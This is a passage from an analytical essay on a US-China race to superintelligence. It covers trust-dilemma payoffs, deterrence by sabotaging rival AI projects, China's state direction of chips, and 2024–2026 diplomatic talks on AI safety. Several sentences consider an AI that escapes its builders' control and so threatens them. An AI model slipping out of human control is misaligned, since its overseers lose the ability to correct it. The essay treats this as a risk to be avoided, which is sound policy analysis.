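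Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. Real governments may notice late or misjudge how far others have got, so a country might hope to finish before its rivals realise what is happening. But the argument for racing depends on the rival already taking superintelligence seriously, since otherwise there would be no one to race against.

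If both assumptions hold, war becomes more likely. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack. The strongest reply is that attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous, and states have usually accepted a rival's new weapons instead. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a Chinese bomb did not threaten to eliminate the American deterrent. A state could also begin with a cyberattack, which might seem less likely to start a war.

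Loss of control also becomes more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army would threaten the country that built it if that country could not control it. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop new safety methods. Supporters can reply that AI would speed up safety research as well, and that a careful leader could use its lead to slow down. This is possible, but in a close race the lead would be small.

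The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is to American democracy. The few people who controlled an American superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Racing would also require secrecy and leave little time to design checks on those people's power. Supporters of racing can answer that risking American democracy is better than letting China's government dominate the world. But they are assuming that China would otherwise win, and their case is weaker if both countries could hold back.

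### How much trust restraint needs

Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their table prints these last two scores in reverse, but their definition of a trust dilemma requires this order.)

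Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification does not have to be perfect. But the required confidence depends heavily on the scores.

| Score for racing alone | Score for holding back alone | Confidence needed |
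|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 8 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 8 | −20 | 91% |
| 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

The final row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the rows with a score of −20, the state considers being left behind a disaster, as many supporters of racing do. Katzke and Futerman could reply that racing together might be almost as disastrous, which would lower the required confidence again. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much worse losing a race is than racing together, and less about game theory.

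Their own example of how a state might reason requires far more trust than their table does. In the example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

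Verification could provide some of this confidence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which other countries could see. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and can check without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails this test but think superintelligence could pass it.

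That distinction is probably the weakest part of their argument. Companies train increasingly capable general models for ordinary customers, and nobody has agreed where superintelligence begins. As *Safety Features* notes, nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no such physical trace in a data centre. An agreement could instead limit the computing power used to train any one model, perhaps enforced by controls built into the chips. That limit would become less reliable if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or to build the same models with much less computing power.

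### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest how rivals could restrain each other without trust. A country that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project. They would have reason to do so because a superintelligence would threaten their survival if that country controlled it, and would threaten everybody if it did not. They might secretly damage its training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

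Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear principle that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it has to work before the dangerous technology exists, so rivals must notice the project in time. To make this deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them.

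The proposal has an advantage over a race, since fear of sabotage would slow both sides. It also does not depend on companies pausing voluntarily. Hendrycks and colleagues think such pauses cannot stop governments from seeking military dominance. They believe the leading AI powers already face the threat of mutual sabotage. Yet American companies have kept building more capable models since the paper appeared, so any such threat has not been strong enough to stop them.

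Barnett and Scher point out that this kind of deterrence requires a difficult balance, with security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and interfere with it. A merger intended to improve security could therefore undermine deterrence. Data centres are easy to find as long as training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but a spy may still struggle to distinguish a routine model from one about to make a decisive breakthrough. A false alarm could provoke an attack on a harmless project, and the threat would be useless if a real breakthrough went unnoticed.

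Escalation is a further problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make projects very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage. States would then have only missile strikes to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might doubt that its rival would risk war over a data centre, and if it was wrong, the two could end up fighting. Sabotage seems more useful as a reason for governments to negotiate than as a permanent substitute for an agreement.

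### How far the state leads AI in China

China does not appear to have merged its frontier developers into one project. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2025 it set targets for the use of AI across most of the economy. But companies build the leading models. Alibaba funds its models from its large commercial business, and DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund. The state is a funder, a customer and a strict regulator, and its informal influence over private companies is hard for outsiders to measure. Public evidence does not show that it sets the pace of their work in the way Groves set the pace for his contractors.

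State direction is much clearer in chipmaking. China launched its third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret effort that people familiar with it called China's version of the Manhattan Project. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It could generate the necessary light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

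The comparison with the atomic bomb fits this effort better than it fits a project to build AGI. The product is clearly defined, the engineers know it can work because ASML already makes it, and the state is secretly directing companies and research institutes towards one result. If it succeeds, American export controls will do less to hold back Chinese AI.

Chinese companies have made some safety commitments, though fewer than leading American companies have. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. In March 2025, METR, an American group that tests AI models, found that 12 companies had published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers, form safety teams and be more open about risks. An industry alliance with close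 links to the government organised the commitments.

China also imposes some legally binding duties on AI companies. Since August 2023 companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules mainly concern political content, fraud and social stability, so they are poor evidence that China would delay a model because it might escape control. But they give regulators an established procedure for keeping a model off the market, which the United States lacks.

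American observers have sometimes overestimated Chinese progress. DeepSeek's R1 model caused panic in January 2025, but *Safety Features* cites later analysis that its performance was predictable from existing trends. The wartime fear of a German bomb is a warning against the same mistake. The separate intelligence office that the paper proposes would have less reason to exaggerate the threat than people whose budgets depended on it.

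### American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China began official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it showed that the two countries could state a common limit.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result of the September meeting was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said both had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

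At the November meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set basic safety limits. It added that, by Trump's account, they discussed superintelligence but didn't go into a specific definition. Any agreement to limit superintelligence would need such a definition.

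The Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific meeting that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

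The talks do not yet limit how fast either country develops AI, but they could still help in an emergency, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's systems and both had to find out whether the attack was deliberate. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

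### Whether the rival defeats restraint at home

Competition with China is a weak argument against many safety measures. Protecting model weights makes it harder for China to copy American work, so it helps preserve the lead. Reporting incidents and testing for dangerous abilities take some time, but they can prevent an accident that would set the whole industry back.

The United States can also pause briefly without losing its lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. OpenAI's two-week pause that August equalled about 7 per cent of that gap. An American frontier developer's nearest competitors are usually other American companies, so much of the pressure that companies blame on a race is domestic. A rule that applied to all American developers could remove that domestic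 pressure without China's agreement.

Gan's common rule, without a time limit, adds 51 months to development, which is longer than any plausible American lead. If China kept going, it could overtake the United States and create the danger the rule was meant to prevent. A slowdown that long needs an agreement with China, or export controls that slow China by a similar amount.

The US government's decisions suggest that it does not always treat speed as essential. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 18 days, although China was as much a rival then as in September, when Trump rejected a slowdown. The government accepted a delay when it had chosen the reason and controlled the outcome. Chinese officials can likewise cite America's refusal to slow down as a reason to continue. If neither government will discuss a limit until the other shows restraint, the rivalry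 can block an agreement that both would prefer to a race.
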